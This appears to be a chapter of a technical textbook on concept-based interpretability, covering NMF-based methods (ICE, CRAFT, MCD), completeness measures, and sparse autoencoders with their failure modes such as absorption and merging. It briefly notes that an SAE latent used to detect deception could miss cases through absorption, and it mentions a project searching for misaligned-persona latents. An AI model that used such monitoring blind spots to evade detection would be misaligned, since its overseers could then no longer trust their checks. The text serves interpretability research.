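Each row of *P* is a concept direction. Each row of *S* lists how much of each concept is present at one location, and *U* is the remaining error. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) chooses *S* and *P*, with no negative entries, to make *U* as small as possible. Concepts can therefore add to an activation but can't cancel each other, which favours directions that correspond to parts of things.

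In an invented example, a picture has four locations and the layer has three units. NMF finds the directions (2, 1, 0), which a person names "wheel", and (0, 1, 2), which the person names "window":

| Location | Activation (row of *V*) | Wheel (*S*) | Window (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

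At the bottom left, one wheel plus one window gives (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). The fit is exact here, so *U* is zero. Clustering is a special case in which each row of *S* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it could not represent the bottom left as a mixture.

ICE works best at the last layer before the output, where many image classifiers average the activations over all locations and compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Suppose the weights for "van" are (1, 0.5, 0.25). A concept's weight is the sum of the entries in its direction, each multiplied by the matching class weight. That gives 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 for "wheel" and 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for "window". On average, the picture contains 1 unit of wheel and 0.5 of window, so they contribute 2.5 and 0.5 to the class score. The classifier averages the activations to (2, 1.5, 1) and gets 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 3,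 the same total. (A real classifier also adds a constant for each class.) When *U* is not zero, the two totals differ, and the size of the difference is a measure of the explanation's fidelity.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variation as possible and allows negative values. PCA reproduced the classifier's outputs most closely, NMF came close behind, and clustering did worst. In a test with people, NMF did best and PCA worst. Each of the 157 participants used one method and matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Across three combinations of classifier and dataset, accuracy was 63–81% with NMF, 45–79% with clustering and 38–57% with PCA. NMF beat PCA in all three combinations, but its advantage over clustering was statistically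 significant in only one.

Participants often misjudged how well they were doing. In one comparison, those using NMF were right 74% of the time and those using PCA 38%, yet both groups reported about 78% confidence. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

### Splitting and widening concepts

At a late layer, a classifier has merged much of what the pictures of a class have in common, so a single direction may blend several things. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but applies it repeatedly. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of image crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. In user tests, people tended to find the sub-concepts more coherent.

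CRAFT uses plain rectangular crops because classifiers often see them in training, whereas ACE's grey padding produces unfamiliar pictures. It also selects pictures by the class the model assigned, even if that class is wrong, because using only correctly classified pictures could hide the model's mistakes. For example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT's two most influential concepts looked like "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow.

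To rank concepts, Fel and colleagues replace TCAV's derivative with larger changes. They multiply each concept's values by a random number between 0 and 1, pass the altered activation through the rest of the network, and record how the output *Y* varies. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

importance of *i* = E[Var(*Y* | all other multipliers fixed)] / Var(*Y*).

This is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if only concept *i* still varied. In the van example, the output is 2.5 times the first multiplier plus 0.5 times the second. The variances of these two terms are in the ratio 2.5² to 0.5², so "wheel" gets an index of 0.96 and "window" gets 0.04, although they contributed 83% and 17% of the score. The indices are therefore better for ranking concepts than for dividing up a score. If concepts interact, each concept's index includes its interactions,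 so the indices can add up to more than 1. When Fel and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with TCAV's.

CRAFT can also show where a concept appears in a picture. This requires knowing how each value in *S* depends on the pixels, but *S* is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which obtains the derivative from the conditions any solution must satisfy. Any method for making saliency maps can then produce a map for the concept "ski pants" alone.

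*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all combinations of several directions, rather than assuming it is a single direction. The method writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible, then groups activations that can be built from one another. PCA finds the main directions within each group. The part of an activation that is perpendicular to all the concepts is treated as a remainder.

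MCD splits every activation into one piece per concept plus the leftover, and multiplying each piece by the class weights gives its contribution. At the last layer, the contributions always add up to the class score, apart from the constant. Exact addition says little about the quality of the concepts, however, because any division of the space into non-overlapping parts would have the same property. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore measure how much of the class's weight vector *w* lies outside the concepts:

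coverage = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²,

where *w*⊥ is the part of *w* in the leftover. If *w* is (2, 2, 1) and the concepts span only the first two entries, the leftover is (0, 0, 1) and coverage is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89.

In a ResNet-50 image classifier, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach a coverage of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7. But MCD's concepts had about 44 dimensions each, or more than 200 altogether, so its explanation has fewer items to read but uses at least as many dimensions. A stronger advantage is that MCD's concepts need not be perpendicular. In a picture of a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, while the versions with perpendicular concepts put nearly the whole dog into one concept.

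Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately do nothing to make the concepts easier to read, because that could make the model look more understandable than it is. They accept that the results may confuse people without expertise.

### Measuring completeness

The coverage score applies to a model's final weights. A more general question is whether the concepts contain enough information to recover the model's predictions. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that TCAV doesn't test this, only whether each concept is related to the prediction.

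Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for any set of concepts. They train a small network to turn the concept values back into an activation, pass this through the model's original upper layers, and count how often the result is correct:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy).

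A completeness score of 0 means the concepts predict the model's answer no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they predict it as well as the full activation. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Either concept alone has a completeness of 0 because it doesn't help predict the answer, but the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss both concepts, because adding either one raises the model's score for "yes" when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present.

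ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members. A concept's share is the average amount by which completeness rises when it joins the set, over every order in which the concepts could join. For *m* concepts with completeness η, the share of concept *i* is

*s*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)],

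where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other concepts and |*S*| is the size of the set. Suppose "wheel" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "window" alone 0.4, and the two together 0.8. "Wheel" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. "Window" adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its share is 0.3. The shares add up to 0.8, and two concepts that always add the same amount get equal shares. In the yes-or-no example, each concept gets 0.5.

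Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. They train the concept directions to maximise it, while rewarding directions that lie close to real examples and differ from one another. Unlike ACE, their method searches all classes together, so they could see that one grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. It also recovered known shapes from synthetic pictures better than ACE did.

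For a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. One was harsh criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another was milder criticism, with words such as "not" and "too". Adding harsh phrases to reviews lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding milder ones lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the milder concept had the larger ConceptSHAP share, 0.31 against 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsh concept doesn't cover. A concept that changes the output a lot may still add little information beyond what the other concepts provide.

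A set of concepts can be nearly complete and still make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues point out that the model may then be relying on something hard to explain.

### A common framework and its guarantees

Kůr and colleagues show that ICE, CRAFT, MCD and similar methods share one structure, which they call a concept autoencoder. An encoder turns an activation into concept values, and a decoder turns them back into an approximate activation. In ICE, the encoder fits a row of *S* for each location and the decoder multiplies it by *P*. Passing the rebuilt activation through the model's upper part *g* gives a reconstructed model. Strictly speaking, the explanation describes this model rather than the original.

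They define three errors, each a root mean square, which means squaring the differences, averaging over inputs and taking the square root:

- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations.
- Fidelity error is the distance between the outputs of the original and reconstructed models.
- Completeness error is the distance that would remain if the best possible function predicted the original outputs from the concept values.

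Yeh and colleagues compare the predictions made from their concepts with the correct labels, so a set of concepts could score well because its predictions are right where the model's are wrong. The completeness error instead compares the predictions made from the concepts with the model's own outputs.

The errors are related by

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

The first part holds because the decoder followed by *g* is one way to predict the outputs from the concepts, and the best way can't be worse. In the second part, *L* is the Lipschitz constant of *g*, which limits how much *g* can magnify a change. If *L* is 2, moving the activation by some distance changes the output by at most twice that distance. With a reconstruction error of 0.1, the fidelity error is therefore at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and so is the completeness error. An error of 0.2 will rarely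 change the predicted class if the model's top two scores usually differ by 5, but it often could if they usually differ by 0.1.

The bound is conservative. In tests on ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that have little effect on the upper part of the model, whereas *L* is based on the most sensitive direction.

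The same framework shows when the contributions of individual concepts can be trusted to add up. If the decoder and *g* are both linear apart from a constant, as in ICE at the last layer, the contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed model's score, so the only discrepancy with the original model is the fidelity error. For a nonlinear decoder, Kůr and colleagues derived an upper bound on the additional discrepancy, but in their tests the bound was at least hundreds of times too large, so it is useless as a practical guarantee.

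None of these guarantees covers whether the concepts mean anything to people. An encoder could use every neuron in the layer as a concept and copy the activations unchanged. All three errors would be zero, but the user would learn nothing new. An encoder could also replace the values for "wheel" and "window" with their sum and difference. The errors would stay the same because the decoder could recover the original values, but people have no word for the difference between the two. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

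### What users find

At 25 clusters per class, ACE initially produces 25,000 clusters for a classifier with 1,000 classes, which is too many to review easily. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool designed to help people without AI expertise explore such collections. The tool removes concepts whose TCAV scores fail a significance test and groups similar ones from different classes. A user might then see that "white wolf" and "Samoyed", a breed of white dog, share a concept for white fur, which suggests why a classifier could confuse them.

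Some concepts are incoherent, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to errors in segmentation or clustering, or to the network treating things as similar when people do not. These concepts were rare in their experiments and never among a class's top five. Other concepts look like duplicates. ACE found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them or the method had split one concept into three.

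Background concepts need more care because they can reveal faults in the classifier. If the classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, "snowy background" is the most useful concept in the explanation, even though it may look like noise. Deleting every concept that isn't part of the object would make the explanation tidier but could hide this fault from the user.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the incoherent clusters by naming candidate concepts first. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and whose outlined regions overlap sufficiently with the object. The concept's direction is the average activation of 100 segments that show the attribute minus the average for 100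 segments that show other attributes. In convolutional networks, ConEx masks each segment's surroundings at every layer so that the background doesn't affect the direction.

To estimate a concept's influence on a prediction, ConEx blanks out the regions where the concept appears and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the influence is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Elisha and colleagues compared the methods by revealing the concepts in each picture one after another and measuring how well the classifier did. On ResNet-50, ConEx scored 51.2, MCD 48.2, ACE 44.9 and ICE 43.7. They also asked 58 people to match highlighted regions to concepts from five classes, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Participants were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, whose designers had chosen not to make its concepts easier to read.

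ConEx gains this clarity by giving up part of the purpose of discovery, because its concepts again come from a list, this time written by a language model. A jersey will appear in the explanation of "basketball" only if GPT-4o lists one. The overlap requirement also favours attributes of the object, so the explanation could miss a reliance on a snowy background. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language model may carry over into the explanations.

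## Discovering and naming concepts with sparse autoencoders

Clustering and matrix factorisation usually describe each class of pictures with a few dozen concepts at most. A language model writes about subjects as different as case law and Korean grammar, so it probably represents far more concepts than that, perhaps more than there are neurons in any of its layers. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for this many concepts. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them.

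### Why one neuron can have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They can infer little about the input from this neuron's activity, because any of the four could have caused it.

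A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this hypothesis on very small networks.

A layer with only two numbers can store two concepts without overlap if their directions are at right angles. To store three, it can space the directions evenly, 120° apart: (1, 0) for "Korean", (−0.5, 0.87) for "recipe" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "citation". We can then read a concept's value by measuring how far the activation lies along its direction and applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A Korean text gives 1 for "Korean" and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU removes the two false readings.

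| Concepts in the text | Activation | "Korean" | "Recipe" | "Citation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean, recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Korean, recipe, citation | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one concept is present, too low when two are, and useless when three are, because the directions cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. The example also shows how a neuron can end up with several meanings. The second number in the activation goes up for recipes and down for citations, even though each concept has its own direction.

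Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. Similar networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps can be much smaller than in this two-dimensional example.

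Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off and helps predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three words in the others. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition. This problem persuaded Bricken and colleagues to give up their hope of training language models without superposition and reading the neurons directly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds that concepts can have perpendicular directions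 that don't line up with the neurons. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet would have this effect on any concept that had its own neuron.

Neurons may also be more useful than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, describe the model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a reason to try SAEs, but they don't establish that SAEs are better.

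### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let *a* be an activation, and let the SAE have *n* latents, usually many more than *a* has entries. The encoder computes the latents' values, *z*, and the decoder computes the rebuilt activation, *â*:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*a* − *b*) + *t*)

*â* = *Dz* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *E* is the direction the encoder uses to detect one latent. Each column of *D* is the direction that latent contributes to the rebuilt activation, and these columns form the dictionary. The list *b* is a baseline shared by all activations, and *t* contains one offset per latent, which acts as a threshold if it is negative. The SAE learns all four by minimising

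loss = |*a* − *â*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the latents' values, which can't be negative, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the SAE could rebuild every activation from many small contributions, none of which would need to be meaningful.

Now suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the example and uses them in both *E* and *D*. Let *b* be zero, each offset −0.1, and λ 0.2. For the activation (2.1, 0.2):

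1. Multiplying by the three directions gives 2.1 for "Korean", −0.88 for "recipe" and −1.22 for "citation".
2. Adding the offsets gives 2.0, −0.98 and −1.32.
3. ReLU leaves 2.0, 0 and 0, so one latent is active.
4. The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0) = (2.0, 0).
5. The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, so the loss is 0.45.

With an offset of zero, the latent's value would be 2.1. The reconstruction error would fall to 0.04, but the penalty would rise to 0.42, for a loss of 0.46. The penalty thus makes the SAE underestimate the values of the latents it uses.

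The encoder is also too simple to always find the best combination. For the Korean recipe, whose activation is (0.5, 0.87), it gives both latents a value of 0.4 instead of the true value of 1. Slower methods search for the best values for each activation. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because it can handle very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activations). They also chose it partly because a stronger method might recover concepts that the model itself can't access, since an MLP layer computes its neurons in much the same way as the encoder computes its latents.

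### Ways of enforcing sparsity

Later variants limit the number of active latents directly, so they don't need the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. This avoids the underestimation, and it gave better reconstructions than the penalty with the same number of active latents.

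TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), fixes only the average number. For a batch of *B* activations, it pools all the latents' values and keeps the *kB* largest, so some activations get more latents than others. During training, whether a latent is active therefore also depends on the rest of the batch. To avoid this after training, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes replacing the selection with a fixed threshold, estimated from the values kept in the batches. A third variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

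Suppose the encoder gives four latents the values 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2 for input A, and 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for input B:

| Rule | Values kept for A | Values kept for B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK with *k* = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.1 | 3.0, 1.5, 0.2 | 0.9 |

JumpReLU discards the 2.0 and keeps the 0.2 because the second latent has a high threshold and the fourth a low one.

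In large SAEs, many latents "die", meaning they stop activating during training and, without special measures, never recover. Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die in their tests. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and training dead latents to reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

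An SAE can reconstruct activations well with few active latents and still not learn meaningful concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent.

### From a one-layer model to public collections

By 2011, researchers were training SAEs directly on images and finding simple patterns such as edges. The current interest in using SAEs on language models dates from 2023, when several groups trained them on the activations of small models. Bricken and colleagues took a model with one layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They studied 4,096 latents from one run in detail and argued that most were easier to interpret than the neurons.

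In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to large language models. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and made a version of the chatbot that mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power, so the reconstructions had lost much of the information GPT-4 uses. That year, *Discover-then-Name* extended the method to images, using CLIP.

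After simpler methods outperformed SAEs on known concepts in two large evaluations, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAEs lower priority. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) proposes one alternative, a return to matrix factorisation that allows negative values in one of the two matrices, and reports better steering than with SAEs.

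The method is still widely used. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists SAEs for recent open models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Independent researchers contributed most of these SAEs, but Alibaba has contributed a collection called Qwen Scope. One listed project looks for latents linked to misaligned personas, which are sets of undesirable character traits that a model can adopt.

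Researchers also use SAEs to study data. Peng and colleagues describe a project that searched speeches in Congress for concepts that predict the speaker's party. The latents from the speeches included "the national debt or debt ceiling" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn". Peng and colleagues suggest similar searches for concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict patients' health. Other researchers had used a closely related method, the transcoder, to trace how a language model does addition or plans the next line of a poem. A transcoder predicts a later layer's activation instead of rebuilding the same one.

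### Splitting and absorption

A concept can split across several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined latents for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, they found two latents for words starting with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. They detected splits by training a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent clearly improves the probe, the concept is probably split. Splitting is more common in sparser SAEs. They don't consider it a serious problem, since both latents are easy to recognise and some users may prefer the finer distinction.

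Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active for most of them but not for "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could read its first letter from the activation. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but it had little effect when Chanin and colleagues had already removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction.

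The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE with a latent for each needs both latents at a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under TopK, it also frees a place for another latent. The SAE then has to keep the main "starts with S" latent at zero for "short", which the encoder can do by subtracting the "short" direction from the direction it uses to detect "starts with S". The main latent's decoder direction doesn't change, so examining that direction alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

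Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one concept never occurs without another. In tests with artificial data, an SAE recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one but still recovered the other two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. If someone uses a latent to detect deception, these missed activations could be the most dangerous kind of error, because the latent may work on every example the person checks.

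### Merging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE can also merge concepts that tend to occur together when it has too few latents to represent them all. Suppose 30% of pictures show a dog without a lead, 10% show a dog with a lead, none show a lead without a dog, and the SAE has one latent. If the latent points exactly along "dog", it misses every lead, and the average squared error is 0.10. If its direction is instead 0.96 parts "dog" and 0.29 parts "lead", it reconstructs a dog without a lead slightly less accurately, but the average error falls to 0.07, so training favours the mixture.

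The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this merging, because adding some "lead" to the latent never makes it active more often. Merging requires only a correlation between the two concepts, not a hierarchy. If the correlation is negative, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second concept.

To look for merging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had merged two concepts and a new latent took over one of them, the old latent's direction should change. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance. They found merging in SAEs of every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but much more in the smaller ones. Making an SAE larger reduces merging but increases absorption.

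Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, were an attempt to solve absorption. They add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

loss = Σ |*a* − *â*ₘ|²,

where *â*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the sum runs over several values of *m*. They can limit the number of active latents with any of the rules above. The smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short", so its "starts with S" latent has to be active for "short" as well. But a small dictionary is exactly where merging is worst. Chanin and colleagues got better latents by adjusting how much each dictionary counts towards the loss, though neither defect disappeared.

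### Do latents form hierarchies?

If an SAE has one latent for "tennis" and another for "tennis racket", a user would expect the first to be active whenever the second is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tests such expectations by comparing six types of SAE on image activations from CLIP, Gemma 4 and DINOv2, which was trained on images without text.

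For most of the SAEs, they built the hierarchy afterwards from half a million images, linking a general latent to a specific one if the general one was usually active when the specific one was. On another half a million images, they checked whether the specific latents covered a narrower range of images and whether latents under the same parent were similar. They also compared how strongly linked latents activated, since stronger evidence for "tennis racket" should usually come with stronger evidence for "tennis".

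Even an ordinary TopK SAE produced sensible groups. About a third of its latents for CLIP belonged to the hierarchy, and child latents were usually narrower than their parents. But most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE that nests different limits on the number of active latents, instead of dictionaries of different sizes. On average, 1,147 of its latents were at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for the TopK SAE. One of its hierarchies put chickens and angels under "birds", the angels presumably because of their wings, and put roosters, hens and eggs under chickens.

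Activation strengths were less consistent. When a specific latent became more active, the general one often weakened without turning off, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still had the soft kind. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activation values might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

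Building a hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve the problem. One type, H-SAE, gives each of 361 general latents 16 specific ones. The general latents were reliably active alongside their specific ones, as the design requires, but the supposedly specific latents were hardly ever narrower than their general latents, and many had no clear meaning.

A hierarchy can also reflect the model's training more than the way people group things. One SAE for CLIP placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so the shared word probably brought swimming pools and billiard tables together. Grandien and colleagues measured similarity between images with the models' own activations, and people might disagree with some of the scores.

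### Giving latents names

Nobody can name 16 million latents by hand. For text, researchers usually have a language model do it:

1. Collect texts in which the latent is strongly active and others in which it is inactive or weak.
2. Show both sets to a language model, and ask what the strongly activating texts have in common. The answer becomes the description.
3. Give a language model the description and some new texts, and ask it to predict where the latent will be active.
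4. Compare the predictions with the latent's actual values. The closer they are, the higher the score.

Some of the results would be hard to get by matching words. A latent described as "Byzantine Empire" activates on that phrase, on fighting between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, and on French and Spanish references to the Eastern Roman Empire. Other latents are more superficial, such as one for "something that ends in 'it'".

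For images, CLIP can supply the names because it scores how well any word fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect, a method for naming single neurons, runs a set of pictures through both CLIP and the network under study. It gives each neuron the word whose CLIP scores across the pictures most closely match the neuron's activations. If a neuron is active for only the second and fifth pictures, the best word is one that fits those two and not the others.

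*Discover-then-Name* uses a shortcut that works because the SAE explains CLIP's own activations. A latent's dictionary direction is then in the same space as CLIP's representations of words, so the two can be compared without any pictures:

name of latent *i* = the word *v* with the largest cos(*d*ᵢ, *T*(*v*)),

where *d*ᵢ is the latent's direction, *T*(*v*) is CLIP's representation of the word, and cos is the cosine similarity, the result of multiplying and adding after scaling both lists to length 1. In an invented example with two dimensions, the latent's direction is (0.8, 0.6), "striped" is (1, 0) and "zebra" is (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.80 and 0.96, so the latent gets the name "zebra". If the vocabulary didn't contain "zebra", the same latent would be called "striped".

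The vocabulary consisted of the 20,000 most common English words. Some names fitted well even for pictures from datasets not used to train the SAE. The pictures for "asleep", for example, showed sleeping animals of different species. In a user study, people judged whether the pictures that most activated a latent had something in common and whether the name described it. They found the SAE's latents more consistent than CLIP's neurons, which the researchers had named with CLIP-Dissect. Latents were less consistent, and their names less accurate, when the similarity between direction and word was lower. Users can therefore treat a low similarity as a sign that the nearest word may be a poor description.

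### Errors that naming scores miss

A description can get a high score even if it is much too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored well. Suppose the word "stop" occurs in 100 texts and the latent is active in 20 of them. The description correctly predicts all 20, so its recall (the share of actual activations it predicts) is 100%. But it also predicts activity in the other 80, so its precision (the share of its predictions that are correct) is only 20%. If the test consists mostly of texts that activate the latent, the score depends on recall, and the 80 errors barely lower it. The problem is worse in larger SAEs because their latents are more specific, so a broad description is more likely to be wrong.

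Measuring precision properly requires checking a description against many texts in which the latent might be inactive, which takes a lot of computation if a large language model makes every prediction. Gao and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation and describes a latent with short word patterns. It finds the shortest piece of text that still activates the latent, then tests which words in it can be replaced. For one latent in GPT-2, a small early language model, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Word patterns are too limited to describe many concepts, so a low score may be due to the method as much as to the latent.

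Strongly activating examples also can't show where a latent should be active but isn't. Someone who read the top examples for the "starts with S" latent would reasonably give it that name. The name's score would suffer only if the test happened to include "short" or another S word that fails to activate the latent.

A latent can even stop activating when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the active latents stayed active. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the most common latents nearly always stayed active. Rare ones did so 65% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 active latents, and only 50% when it allowed 128, even though the reconstructions improved.

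The cause is the cutoff between the latents that TopK keeps and those it discards. A latent just above the cutoff can drop below it if a paraphrase slightly raises another latent's value. In one SAE, the latents nearest the cutoff became inactive 94% of the time, and those farthest above it less than 1%. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps the values of active latents above those of competing latents when the wording changes, which raised the figure for rare latents by about nine percentage points. Some rare latents may respond to a particular word or construction, and these should become inactive when a paraphrase removes it. A description of such a latent should mention the wording, but top examples alone may not show whether the latent responds to wording or meaning.

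Naming scores also differ little between SAEs that have learned their directions and SAEs that mostly haven't. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for versions with parts fixed at or near random values. The scores test only when a latent is active, not what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that latents with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the model's output.

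## Training models to use the user's concepts

Probes and latents can both pick out concepts that barely affect the output, because the explanation is added after the model has learned how to compute its answers. The third approach trains the model to compute its answer from named concepts, so that the concepts in the explanation are the ones the output depends on.

Madsen and colleagues turn this into two tests. An explanation should predict how changing a concept will affect the output before anyone makes the change. The change should also be of a kind that occurred during training, because otherwise the model may just respond erratically to unfamiliar activations. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that either test is met.

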